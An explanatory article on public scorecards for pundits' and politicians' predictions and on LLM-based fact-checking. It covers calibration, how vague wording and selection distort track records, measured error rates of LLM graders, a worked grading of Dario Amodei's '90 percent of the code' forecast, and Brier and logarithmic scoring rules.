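# Scorecards for Pundits' and Politicians' Predictions, and Automated Fact-Checking

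## Why public predictions and claims go unchecked, and two proposed remedies

Commentators and politicians make many checkable predictions and factual claims in public, and they face few consequences when they are wrong. "Commentator", or "pundit", here means anyone who gives opinions on public affairs in the media, on a podcast or online, paid or not. Two proposed remedies are scorecards and automated fact-checks. A scorecard is a public record of a commentator's past predictions, with a grade for each and a summary score. An automated fact-check is a verdict that software produces on a factual claim, nowadays usually with a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read, search, write and judge statements.

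### Why a wrong forecast costs so little

Around the 2020 US election, Mick Mulvaney, formerly Donald Trump's acting chief of staff, published an article headlined "If He Loses, Trump Will Concede Gracefully". Trump lost and refused to concede, and a riot at the Capitol followed. CBS News later hired Mulvaney as a commentator. According to a column in HeraldNet, a top CBS News executive explained that Mulvaney would help with access to Republicans before the midterm elections.

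That case is unusually clear, because the forecast was in the headline and everybody knows how it came out. Usually nobody has kept a record of the forecast. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has measured experts' predictions since the 1980s, and the journalist Dan Gardner observe in their popular book *Superforecasting* that people soon forget old forecasts, as they do old news, and that hardly anyone asks pundits to reconcile what they said with what happened. Farrell (2009), in *The Market for Predictions*, complained that American public debate has no very good "repositories of public memory". He added that a pundit who makes the same mistake as many prominent colleagues can point to them, and can probably count on them for a defence.

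Even when somebody has kept a record of the forecast, its wording often protects the speaker. In "there could be a devastating recession in the next six months", for example, the word "could" doesn't specify a probability. *How to Win at Forecasting* (Tetlock, 2012) notes that people interpret "could" by context. They might take it to mean one in ten million if the sentence is about an asteroid striking in the next 25 seconds, but 60 or 70% if somebody insists that a thing "really could happen". *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a range of 10% to 90% for "might happen". Leaving out the date also protects the speaker. A passage from *Superforecasting* in Econlib (2015) calls a forecast without a time frame absurd, but concedes that forecasters routinely make them. Speakers can also attach conditions to a forecast. In a parody by Tetlock that Farrell quotes,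 China will break up into regional fiefdoms, but only if its leaders mishandle certain trade-offs, global growth stalls for long enough, and some further condition is met.

A pundit whose forecast has plainly failed can still say that it almost came true, or that it eventually will. Tetlock also found pundits defending a failed forecast as "the right mistake". For example, Dick Morris, a Republican pollster who had expected Mitt Romney to win the presidency in 2012, admitted the error but argued that underestimating Romney would have been far worse.

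Governments, businesses and the public mostly use forecasts without demanding evidence of accuracy, which Tetlock and Gardner call a demand-side problem. They attribute it partly to forecasts' other uses, such as entertaining people or assuring partisans that their side will win. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Gardner and Tetlock's 2011 essay *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, repeated a story from a well-connected reporter. A major media firm in the Washington area had abandoned a large project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. The story is second-hand and the firm is unnamed, so it is weak evidence, though the Mulvaney hire is consistent with it.

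Tetlock thinks pundits hedge because they fear someone will catch them in a clear mistake. Farrell doubts that this fear has much effect, since so few people check. If Farrell is right, there are already plenty of bold forecasts specific enough to grade. But once someone starts collecting them, pundits will have the motive to be vague that Tetlock describes.

### Three kinds of checkable statement

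In *Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that works on preparing for advanced AI, outlines a tool for tracking how reliable public figures are. It sorts their statements into factual claims, predictions and promises, each settled by different evidence.

A factual claim is about the past or the present, such as "unemployment fell last year". The evidence already exists in a statistics office's tables, a voting record or a transcript, and the checker has to find it and compare the claim with it.

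Nobody can check a prediction such as "unemployment will be below 4% next December" until the figure is published. Settling a prediction means deciding, by a stated rule and evidence, whether it came true. Someone should set the rule beforehand, specifying which country's figure counts, which source to use, and what happens if the statistics office later revises the figure.

A promise resembles a prediction, but the speaker has some control over the outcome. Checking "I will cut income tax in my first year" requires evidence of what the speaker did and when. A broken promise may result from bad faith, a hostile legislature, or changed circumstances, so it is a poor guide to whether the person can foresee events.

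Opinions such as "the tax is unfair" fall outside all three. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact asks whether a statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable" and does not check opinions. According to a report on the site by WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, it does not check predictions either. This makes sense, because a fact-checker can't publish a verdict on something that hasn't happened, but it means that pundits who talk only about the future can avoid being fact-checked.

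Real statements often combine a prediction with a causal claim. If someone says "The tax increase will cause a recession by spring," anyone can check in spring whether there is a recession, but whether the tax caused it will still be open, because recessions have other causes. If the tax never passes, nobody can test either part. The economist John Cochrane, in another reply to Gardner and Tetlock, wrote that the vast majority of economists spend most of their time on such "if" questions.

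### What a probability means, and what calibration is

A prediction is much easier to grade when it includes a number. Tetlock told Wharton Magazine, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, that "Greece could leave the eurozone by the end of 2017" might mean a 1% chance or a 99% chance. "There is a 70% chance" commits the speaker to a specific probability, but a single outcome can't prove it right or wrong, because 70% is compatible with the event happening or not happening.

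Someone who gives an event a 70% chance means that events they are this sure of will happen about seven times in ten, so a single outcome shows very little about their accuracy. Tetlock's example is Nate Silver, the statistician whose 2012 election forecasts favoured Barack Obama. If Silver had given Obama an 80% chance two weeks before the vote and Romney had won, Silver's credibility would have collapsed. Tetlock thinks this would have been silly, because an 80% forecast still leaves a 20% chance of a Romney win. People should have trusted Silver somewhat less after such a miss, but not dismissed him.

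A person's stated probabilities can be tested over many forecasts. If about 70% of the things they called 70% likely happen, and the same match holds for the things they called 20% or 90% likely, they are well calibrated. If things they call 90% likely happen only two times in three, they are overconfident. The sample has to be large, because even a perfectly calibrated person could easily see six or eight out of ten forecasts at 70% come true.

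Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Gardner and Tetlock's essay puts them, along with professional bridge players, among the best calibrated professional groups researchers have studied. Forecasters make explicit predictions all the time, soon find out whether it rained, and adjust.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing a lot. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* compares two hypothetical forecasters, one who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, and another who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but in the forecasting tournament that the post describes, the first would have finished around the middle of the field and the second close to the best.

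### Where the two remedies came from

The case for keeping score of pundits goes back mainly to Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which reported that the average expert barely beat random guessing. Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity to get them to take part, so the study did not name the experts it scored. In a radio interview about the book, WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he proposed "systematically monitoring political punditry", arguing that people already monitor weather forecasters, stock market analysts and sometimes doctors. In their 2011 essay, he and Gardner went further, asking readers to imagine running tallies of forecasters' accuracy, and advocates who state in advance what evidence would make them say "I was wrong".

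Small projects tried versions of this. The Nation's *Pundit Accountability Project* describes, from a press release, a project of the same name that clipped video of pundits' predictions so that users could compare them with what happened. Its first list had 23 names, typically the people who had been wrong most consistently, so it can't show how often pundits in general are wrong. PunditTracker had the same aim, which its co-founder explained in *Grading The Predictions Of Pundits* on KUOW, a Seattle radio station. Tetlock's research moved to forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers put probabilities on precisely worded questions with deadlines. Established pundits had little reason to join because, as a piece in Good Authority argued, they are already at the top and an explicit prediction only adds a risk of embarrassment.

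Professional fact-checking developed over the same years and became far better established. Brooks Jackson, a journalist who had checked political claims for CNN in the 1990s, and the political scientist Kathleen Hall Jamieson started FactCheck.org in 2003, according to PolitiFact's *Fact-checking milestone*. PolitiFact grew out of a speech at the 2004 Republican convention, in which Senator Zell Miller attacked John Kerry's record on military spending. The journalist Bill Adair knew that Miller was exaggerating, but the next day's coverage reported Miller's claims and the Kerry campaign's denial, and by PolitiFact's account no one would say who was right. Adair's site opened in August 2007 with a "Truth-O-Meter" that rated single statements and "report cards" that showed each politician's record. Fact-checking therefore had scorecards of a kind almost from the start, but they covered factual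 claims rather than forecasts.

According to a Duke University count republished by Poynter (2023), the number of fact-checking sites rose from 11 in 2008 to 424 in 2022. Growth has since stopped. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in June 2026 and found that more than 30 had stopped posting during 2025, while 10 had started. The Washington Post gave up its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

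Software began to help with fact-checking in the 2010s. In *The State of Automated Factchecking* (2016), the British charity Full Fact promised to make the work "dramatically more effective" with existing technology. Lucas Graves found in the Reuters Institute's *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking* (2018) that the complexity and nuance of most online misinformation still limited what such tools could do, and full automation looked distant. LLMs have changed that judgement. In 2025 software began to write some of the Community Notes on X (corrections that users normally write, and that appear only if raters who usually disagree find them helpful). Forethought judged that a tool for tracking public figures' reliability was more or less technically feasible and that early prototypes existed.

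This is part of a wider interest in using AI to help people find out what is true. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) groups reliability tracking with tools that trace where a claim came from or flag misleading rhetoric. An earlier piece, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) ("epistemics" meaning roughly how people come to know things), distinguishes work that makes AI better at producing true information from work that helps this information spread and be trusted to the right degree. The piece mostly covers the first kind, and says this is because technical projects seem closer to ready, not because the second kind matters less.

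### From a correct verdict to better public knowledge

The same lopsidedness runs through the research on automated fact-checking. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) went through 100 highly cited papers in the field and noted what each said about who would use the technology, by what means and to what end. Few discussed the matter thoroughly, and few had evidence that the strategy they suggested would work. For a scorecard or a fact-check to improve what the public knows, five things have to happen:

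1. Somebody, or some program, produces a correct verdict.
2. The right people see it, above all those who heard the original statement or believe it.
3. They believe the verdict.
4. They change whom they trust.
5. Speakers become more careful.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, so accuracy alone doesn't go far. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 people believe a false claim, a tool judges such claims correctly 90% of the time, one believer in ten sees the verdict, and half of those who see a correct verdict accept it. On average, 450 people end up better informed. Raising the tool's accuracy to 99% would add 45 more, while doubling the share who see the verdict would add 450.

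Getting people to see the verdict is hard. In 2009, Farrell wrote a post lamenting the lack of public memory. The programmer Aaron Swartz replied in the comments that a site called Wrong Tomorrow deserved a link, and that he was frustrated more blogs weren't using it. Farrell had never heard of it. The people who do find such a site may well be those who already distrusted the pundit (self-selection).

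Belief and trust depend on who is judging. Gardner and Tetlock conceded that it would be an enormous challenge to build a centre whose verdicts seemed fair even to committed partisans. Tetlock was more pessimistic in his 2005 book, where he expected "faux rating systems" to appear soon and serve whichever camp felt that honest scoring had treated it unfairly (quoted in *Book Review*, 2019). A person can also accept that one claim was false and still trust the speaker as much as before. Hanson thought that recording accuracy achieves little until people respect the record and think less of those who do badly on it.

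Tetlock hopes that pundits who feel someone is measuring their accuracy "will be more careful about what they say". A scorecard might have this effect on a nervous pundit even if hardly anybody reads it. The support he and his colleagues offered in 2014 came largely from tournaments, where they found little overconfidence among forecasters and suspected that polarised opponents would also learn to make more circumspect claims. But those forecasters had volunteered to give numerical probabilities on questions with set dates. A columnist who hasn't agreed to do that can be careful by going back to vague claims about what "could" happen.

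## Turning public remarks into predictions that can be checked

To score a columnist who never agreed to give probabilities, a scorer has to work from whatever the columnist happened to say. In Forethought's December 2025 sketch of a reliability tracker, software compiles a database of a person's public statements, samples dated claims from it and sorts them by type, has an LLM score each claim, and combines the scores into a rating for each type. Readers would see the rating in their browser, with a warning for unreliable speakers, and could read the verdict on each claim or change the method.

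For predictions, most of the difficulty is in the middle of that list. Somebody has to decide which sentences are predictions, what deadline and condition each one implies, how likely the speaker meant to say the event was, and whether it happened.

Forethought expects an LLM to need thousands of tokens (the word fragments AI companies bill by) to evaluate one claim, and a meaningful record to need between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims. It estimates that assessing one person would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars. That range is too wide to budget with, but even hundreds of dollars is cheap compared with doing the work by hand.

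### Collecting remarks and finding the predictions in them

In 2022, the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein by hand. Holden Karnofsky commissioned the work because he wanted to know whether anyone can foresee technology decades ahead. The three writers are famous for their fiction, so choosing them did not mean selecting people whose forecasts had come true. Arb gave 2 points to a prediction that was unambiguously right, 1 to an ambiguous one or a near miss, and 0 to one that was unambiguously wrong. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

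In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer, of the organisation Sage, puts Arb's project at about eight person-weeks, five of which were spent collecting the material. Spicer tried to get an LLM to extract and score the predictions, testing it on a single newspaper article by Asimov. The article came from the Toronto Star because a New York Times article kept triggering errors from the model's content filter. Of the 14 predictions Arb had found in the Toronto Star article, the model found ten and gave seven of those the same score as Arb.

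The seven-out-of-ten result comes from a tiny sample, and it slightly overstates how well the model did, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's. Two of the four missing predictions were about birth rates, and Spicer guesses that the model left them out as unrelated to technology. The model had probably merged the other two, about a space station and a return to the Moon, with similar predictions.

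The number of predictions also changed from run to run. Even with settings meant to make the output repeatable, OpenAI's GPT-4o found between six and 17 predictions in the same article. A reasoning model, o1, found between 12 and 17. Both models are old now and their successors may well be more consistent, but part of the variation comes from ambiguity in the statements themselves. "We will build a space station and go back to the Moon" could be one prediction or two. If a grader counts such statements as two predictions when they come true and one when they don't, the score goes up even though the forecasts are the same.

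In late 2025 a software developer ran the whole pipeline on a much bigger archive, the episodes of All-In, a podcast on which four technology investors discuss business and politics. The software transcribes each episode and identifies each host by voice, and an LLM picks out predictions from the transcript. For each prediction, the software stores the exact quotation, a cleaned-up summary and topic tags. An LLM with web search then judges the prediction, with citations, as right, wrong, ambiguous (the data are unclear or other factors confuse the matter) or inconclusive (not enough time has passed). The developer built the software by giving a coding agent instructions in English, so attempting this no longer requires a media company's budget.

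Overall, most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip. Accuracy changed somewhat over time, with Jason Calacanis going from 40% right in 2020 to 68% in 2025. These scores are hard to interpret because the hosts chose what to predict. Being right half the time is very good for predictions of surprising events but terrible for predictions of things that nearly always happen.

### How the choice of remarks distorts a record

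A commentator's success rate depends on which predictions are counted, even if every prediction is graded correctly. Suppose a commentator has made 200 predictions and 120 came true, a rate of 60%. A critic who collects the 20 most notorious, of which 4 came true, reports a rate of 20%. Someone who grades only the bold predictions finds 12 right out of 40, or 30%. If the commentator quietly deletes half of the 80 misses, the remaining record shows 120 right out of 160, or 75%.

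Cold Takes' *Track records for those who have made lots of predictions* argues that a few impressive predictions can be very misleading, because successes tend to attract more attention than failures. It discusses the cartoonist Scott Adams, who got attention for highly confident predictions that Donald Trump would win in 2016, but who also gave Joe Biden a 0% chance of winning the Democratic nomination. The post links to evidence that a famous ESPN sports analyst had edited old rankings to make them look better in hindsight. It also links to an independent assessment of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, which found more than twice as many wrong as right.

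Random sampling keeps a grader's bias from affecting which predictions are graded, though Forethought mentions it mainly as a way to save money. The grader lists every prediction in the archive, draws some at random, and grades all of those and no others. If the archive is large, the accuracy rate in a sample of 100 will usually be within ten percentage points of the rate for the whole archive, and in a sample of 400, within five.

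Sampling remarks can't recover any that are missing from the archive, so the collector has to copy remarks as they appear, before they can be deleted. Forethought would also track who deletes old statements and who makes interesting claims, so that people can't earn a good rating by making only uninteresting ones. Scorers need a rule for counting repeated remarks, because a pundit who forecasts the same recession every week for a year could be counted as making one prediction or 52. Sampling remarks doesn't address how the people were chosen, which was the problem with the Pundit Accountability Project's first list.

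### Deadlines, conditions and the word "likely"

One of the All-In hosts said during the pandemic that "No one's gonna go back to the movie theaters." Taken literally, this would be false if even one person bought a ticket. The tracker more sensibly summarized it as a prediction that demand for cinemas would collapse, moviegoing would not recover to its pre-2020 norms, and audiences largely would not return. The prediction was graded "wrong" because audiences came back in large numbers. But according to the same verdict, the industry was still below its 2019 level, roughly as the second part of the summary predicted. A grader who had turned the remark into "box office takings will stay below their 2019 level until 2025" would probably have marked it right.

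Whoever writes the condition therefore has a lot of influence over the grade, and should ideally write it before the outcome is known. This is impossible for old remarks. An LLM that summarizes a 2021 remark in 2025 was probably trained on text about what happened in between, which could unintentionally bias its summary towards or away from the outcome. Having one model write the condition and another settle it doesn't help much, since both would have been trained on such text. Keeping the exact quotation next to the summary, as the All-In tracker does, at least lets readers see how much the two differ.

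Many remarks also have no deadline, so the grader has to supply one. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that grades its own forecasts, allows one year. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report accepts that grade because a forecast needs a date by which it can fail. That seems right for someone who chose the one-year rule. It is harsher on a pundit who didn't set the deadline, but with no deadline the pundit could always say that the prediction might still come true.

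Graders also have to judge how sure the speaker was, and their reading can change the score a lot. Tetlock and colleagues' range for "might happen" ran from 10% to 90%. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so it goes from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). If the event happens, a grader who reads "might" as 90% gives the speaker 0.01, while one who reads it as 10% gives 0.81.

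For vague claims, Forethought's best guess is to take a weighted average across the plausible interpretations, but it doesn't specify whether to average the probabilities or the scores. Averaging the two probabilities above gives 50%, and a Brier score of 0.25. Averaging the two scores gives 0.41. The average score is never better for the speaker than the score of the average probability, because it equals that score plus the variance of the probabilities (here 0.25 + 0.16). Averaging the scores therefore penalizes ambiguity, which averaging the probabilities doesn't do. Averaging the scores seems preferable if the aim is to get pundits to speak plainly, though it relies on the grader's list of readings being fair.

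Arb and the All-In tracker avoided the problem by leaving out probabilities. Spicer thinks a Brier score is inappropriate for predictions like Asimov's and that a subjective grade can still be informative. Without probabilities, however, predictions worded with a cautious "may" and a flat "will" receive the same credit if they come true and the same penalty if they don't.

### How reliably an LLM settles a prediction

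The most carefully measured error rates come from a slightly different task, in which LLMs settled questions that LLMs had also written. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. The agents used these to propose questions about the next few months, searched the web to check that the questions made sense, and added exact criteria and dates. Other agents then rated each question. Of 14,073 questions, the system kept the 1,499 rated "great" for both quality and clarity and "very certainly" possible to settle.

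In January 2026, after the deadlines had passed, three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro settled the questions, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion wherever the three disagreed. An expert forecaster then settled a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four mistakes. The system had reversed yes and no on two questions, and had answered two others that it should have annulled because the necessary data did not exist. Bosse and colleagues estimate that the error rate was about 5% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and that about 4% of the questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

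An error rate of 5% would be fine for most scorecards, but the rate on real punditry is probably much higher. This system discarded nine out of ten of its own questions, and the ones it kept had a date and a named source. Someone grading a podcast can't discard the nine-tenths of the hosts' remarks that are hard to grade without bringing back the selection problem. Nobody has published an error rate for the All-In tracker.

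The agents did worst at establishing that something had not happened. For example, the Gemini agents wrongly answered a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list before the end of 2025. A web search that finds no report of new names doesn't prove that there were none, and the agents had trouble with sites that require users to fill in a search form. Pundits' predictions often pose this problem, because many are about obscure appointments, bills or deals that nobody reports on when they fail to happen.

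The All-In developer checked for bias by having two models from rival companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1, grade the same predictions. They agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong grades. When they disagreed, Grok was more likely to mark the prediction as wrong, but on political predictions both models marked the same number as right. This is decent evidence that the results don't depend on one company's politics, though much weaker evidence that the grades are correct.

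When two models grade a right-or-wrong question differently, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement on 11% of the predictions means an average error rate of at least 5.5%. The average could be much higher, because the models can also make the same mistake. If they did so on another 10% of the predictions, they would still agree 89% of the time, but their average error rate would be 15.5%.

The models are likely to share mistakes because they learned from much the same text and search the same web. Bosse and colleagues observed such shared mistakes. Two agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 of the 1,499 questions, while each disagreed with a third, differently instructed agent on about 100, so some of the apparent consensus came from giving agents the same instructions. On their own, the three Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions, although the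 expert annulled three out of 100. All three tended to accept search snippets at face value, so adding more agents of the same sort would not have helped.

A tracker can measure its error rate only by having a person settle a random sample of questions, as Bosse and colleagues did. Their expert took 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, the sample of 100 took about 22 hours, and all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours.

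Publishing the quotation, the rule and the evidence behind each grade also lets outsiders find mistakes. Forethought thinks auditable methods are probably essential, partly because people with bad ratings will attack the tracker, and sometimes sue it. *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026) describes an automated scorecard for the AI-written forecasts of World Monitor, a site Habib founded. The scorecard covered 32 forecasts in July 2026, but the site withdrew the figures in October after an audit found scoring errors.

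### A worked example: "90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered a question about jobs at an event in Washington (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The 90% prediction therefore had to come true by 10 September 2025.

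This prediction is unusually well suited to grading because it has a number and a date, but people still misquoted it. Fortune (2026) reported that he had said "six to nine months" and "up to 90%". Both changes make the forecast easier to satisfy, and "up to 90%" would cover almost any result. A column in The Information, published a little over six months after the event, said he had predicted 90% of "all code", which is harder to satisfy than "the code" if he meant the code in his own industry or company. The columnist put the question to Claude, Anthropic's own LLM, which answered "Grade: F". The AI Forecast Ledger, a public record of predictions about AI, also grades it a miss.

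Amodei disagreed, telling the businessman Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, he said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed his statements in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, relying partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. It estimated that AI wrote something like 50% of merged code (code that engineers add to the shared codebase) across the company, and around 90% on a minority of teams. If every throwaway script that was of any use was counted, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but hard to measure.

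Redwood Research also turned Amodei's words into a probability. It read "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, and from this inferred a 65% chance of success by month six. Amodei never gave that number, though in the same conversation he gave a probability of "maybe 70 or 80 percent" for a much broader claim about AI matching Nobel Prize winners within a few years. The word "may" makes his twelve-month remark nearly impossible to score. Redwood Research notes that people often repeat the remark as though he had said he expected it to come true.

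The figures kept rising after the deadline. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company's filings for its stock market listing put Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at over 90%. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) refers to Claude's code instead of the company's, which is another denominator. The filings are a more dependable source than a remark in an interview, though "contributions" may not mean the same as merged code.

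There is much less evidence for the world as a whole. Fortune's January article cites a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Two months later, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to the forecast, which the blog had saved a year earlier, expecting it to look laughable. The 2026 post said AI might well be producing 90% or more of all new lines of code, mostly because people were using it to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. This was a guess without data, but it shows how AI's share can reach 90% even if human programmers write as much code as before.

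The grade, then, depends on the reading:

| Whose code | By 10 September 2025 | By 10 March 2026 | By the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | Probably right | Right | Right |
| All merged code at Anthropic | Wrong | Probably wrong | Right, if "contributions" means merged code |
| All code everywhere | Wrong | Disputed | No good figure |

Amodei gave only the first of these dates. In an interview with Patel early in 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that the prediction "happened, at least at some places", which matches the top row. He also called it a very weak criterion and complained that people had taken it to mean that 90% of software engineers would be out of work.

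Forethought's averaging can turn the September 2025 column into a single grade. With weights of 20%, 50% and 30% on the three rows, the forecast earns a fifth of a point. These weights are invented, and a grader who thought Amodei was obviously talking about his company's most advanced teams could put 60% on the top row and award three-fifths of a point. Graders can still disagree about what he meant, but averaging requires them to write down their weights, so others can object to them.

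The fairest grade for Amodei's prediction, as he worded it and for the date he gave, is still "wrong". But Anthropic's own figure had been in the low single digits until February 2025, the month before he spoke. A sceptic who predicted that it would stay there would have been right to bet against 90% by September, but the share across the company was something like 50% by then, so the sceptic would have missed by at least as much as Amodei did.

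## Scoring a forecaster fairly

A scorer can combine a list of yes-or-no predictions, each with a probability and an outcome, into a single score, but some natural formulas reward people for exaggerating. Even with a good formula, the score means little until someone works out what another forecaster would have scored on the same questions.

### Two formulas under which honesty pays

Call the stated probability p, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score of one forecast is

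(p − y)²

and a forecaster's overall Brier score is the average over all their forecasts. A 70% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

−ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

where ln is the natural logarithm. The same 70% forecast scores 0.36 or 1.20. Lower is better for both. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

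Published scores need careful reading because conventions differ. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. Its Brier score also adds the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no", which doubles the score's size. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 if only the "yes" gap is counted and 0.5 if both are, ignoring the sign.

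Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. To see why, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p. The Brier score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and announces p, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q. Her expected logarithmic score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is again at p = q.

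The plain gap between p and y fails this test, as the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an average gap of 0.42 if she says so, but only 0.30 if she claims to be certain. A scorecard built on plain gaps would therefore encourage pundits to claim certainty about everything. Counting hits is a little better. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, class it as proper but not strictly proper, because the only thing that matters about a forecast is which side of 50% it falls on. A forecaster can't improve her expected score by misreporting her belief, but she gets the same credit for saying 51% as for saying 99%.

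Propriety is a guarantee about expected scores. Someone who only cares about finishing first on a leaderboard can still gain by exaggerating.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. When Scott Adams gave Joe Biden a 0% chance of the Democratic nomination, the Brier penalty was 1, so good forecasts on other questions could still improve his average, but the logarithmic penalty was infinite and would keep his average infinite however well he did elsewhere. A scorer who uses logarithms needs a cap, such as treating anything below 1% as 1%. The Brier score seems better for pundits, since the scorer often has to infer probabilities from words, and nobody should get an infinite penalty because the scorer read "no way" as exactly zero.

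### Ten forecasts, seven of which come true

Suppose seven of ten predictions come true, and each is graded with the Brier score, where lower is better. A pundit who said 90% every time gets 0.01 for each of the seven hits and 0.81 for each of the three misses, which averages 0.25. A forecaster who said 70% every time averages 0.21. The pundit was overconfident, and so scores no better than someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time, who also averages 0.25.

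The tie is easier to understand after splitting the Brier score into parts, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy first did in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation. Group the forecasts by stated probability. For each group k, let w be its share of all the forecasts, p the stated probability, and q the fraction of its events that happened. Let ȳ be the fraction that happened overall. Within one group the average Brier score is p² − 2pq + q, and adding and subtracting q² turns this into (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Summing over the groups and rearranging gives

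Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The term Σ w(p − q)² measures miscalibration. Meteorologists call it "reliability", although a high value is bad. The subtracted term, resolution, is large when the events a forecaster called likely happen much more often than the ones they called unlikely. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the events.

In the example, uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three forecasters. The pundit and the coin both miss the true frequency by 20 percentage points, in opposite directions, so miscalibration adds 0.04 to each of their scores. All three have zero resolution because each gave the same number every time.

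Suppose an analyst said 90% for five of the events, all of which happened, and 40% for the other five, two of which happened.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pundit, always 90% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Coin, always 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Analyst, 90% or 40% | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.125 | 0.39 |

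The analyst is slightly miscalibrated but still scores best by a wide margin. The logarithmic score penalises confident misses more heavily, so it also breaks the tie between the pundit and the coin, in the coin's favour.

Real forecasters use many different probabilities, so the scorer has to sort them into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one season of rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins, and the charts look drastically different. Their remedy assumes that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. An algorithm merges neighbouring groups wherever the data violate that order, so nobody has to choose the bins. A pundit with 40 graded predictions has even less data than a season of daily rain forecasts, and the pundit's calibration chart partly reflects the choice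 of bins.

### Easy questions and the need for a baseline

A commentator who makes ten safe predictions at 95%, such as that a popular incumbent will keep her seat or that a central bank won't abolish its currency, and gets all ten right has a Brier score of 0.05² = 0.0025. That is fifty times better than the analyst's score, but anyone could have matched it. A baseline that also assigns 95% to all ten gets 0.0025 too.

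Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, since some things are harder to predict than others. Weather forecasters deal with this by calculating a skill score, which for the Brier score comes to

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative number. The commentator who made safe calls has a skill of exactly 0. With the coin as the baseline, the analyst's skill is 0.5 and the overconfident pundit's is 0.

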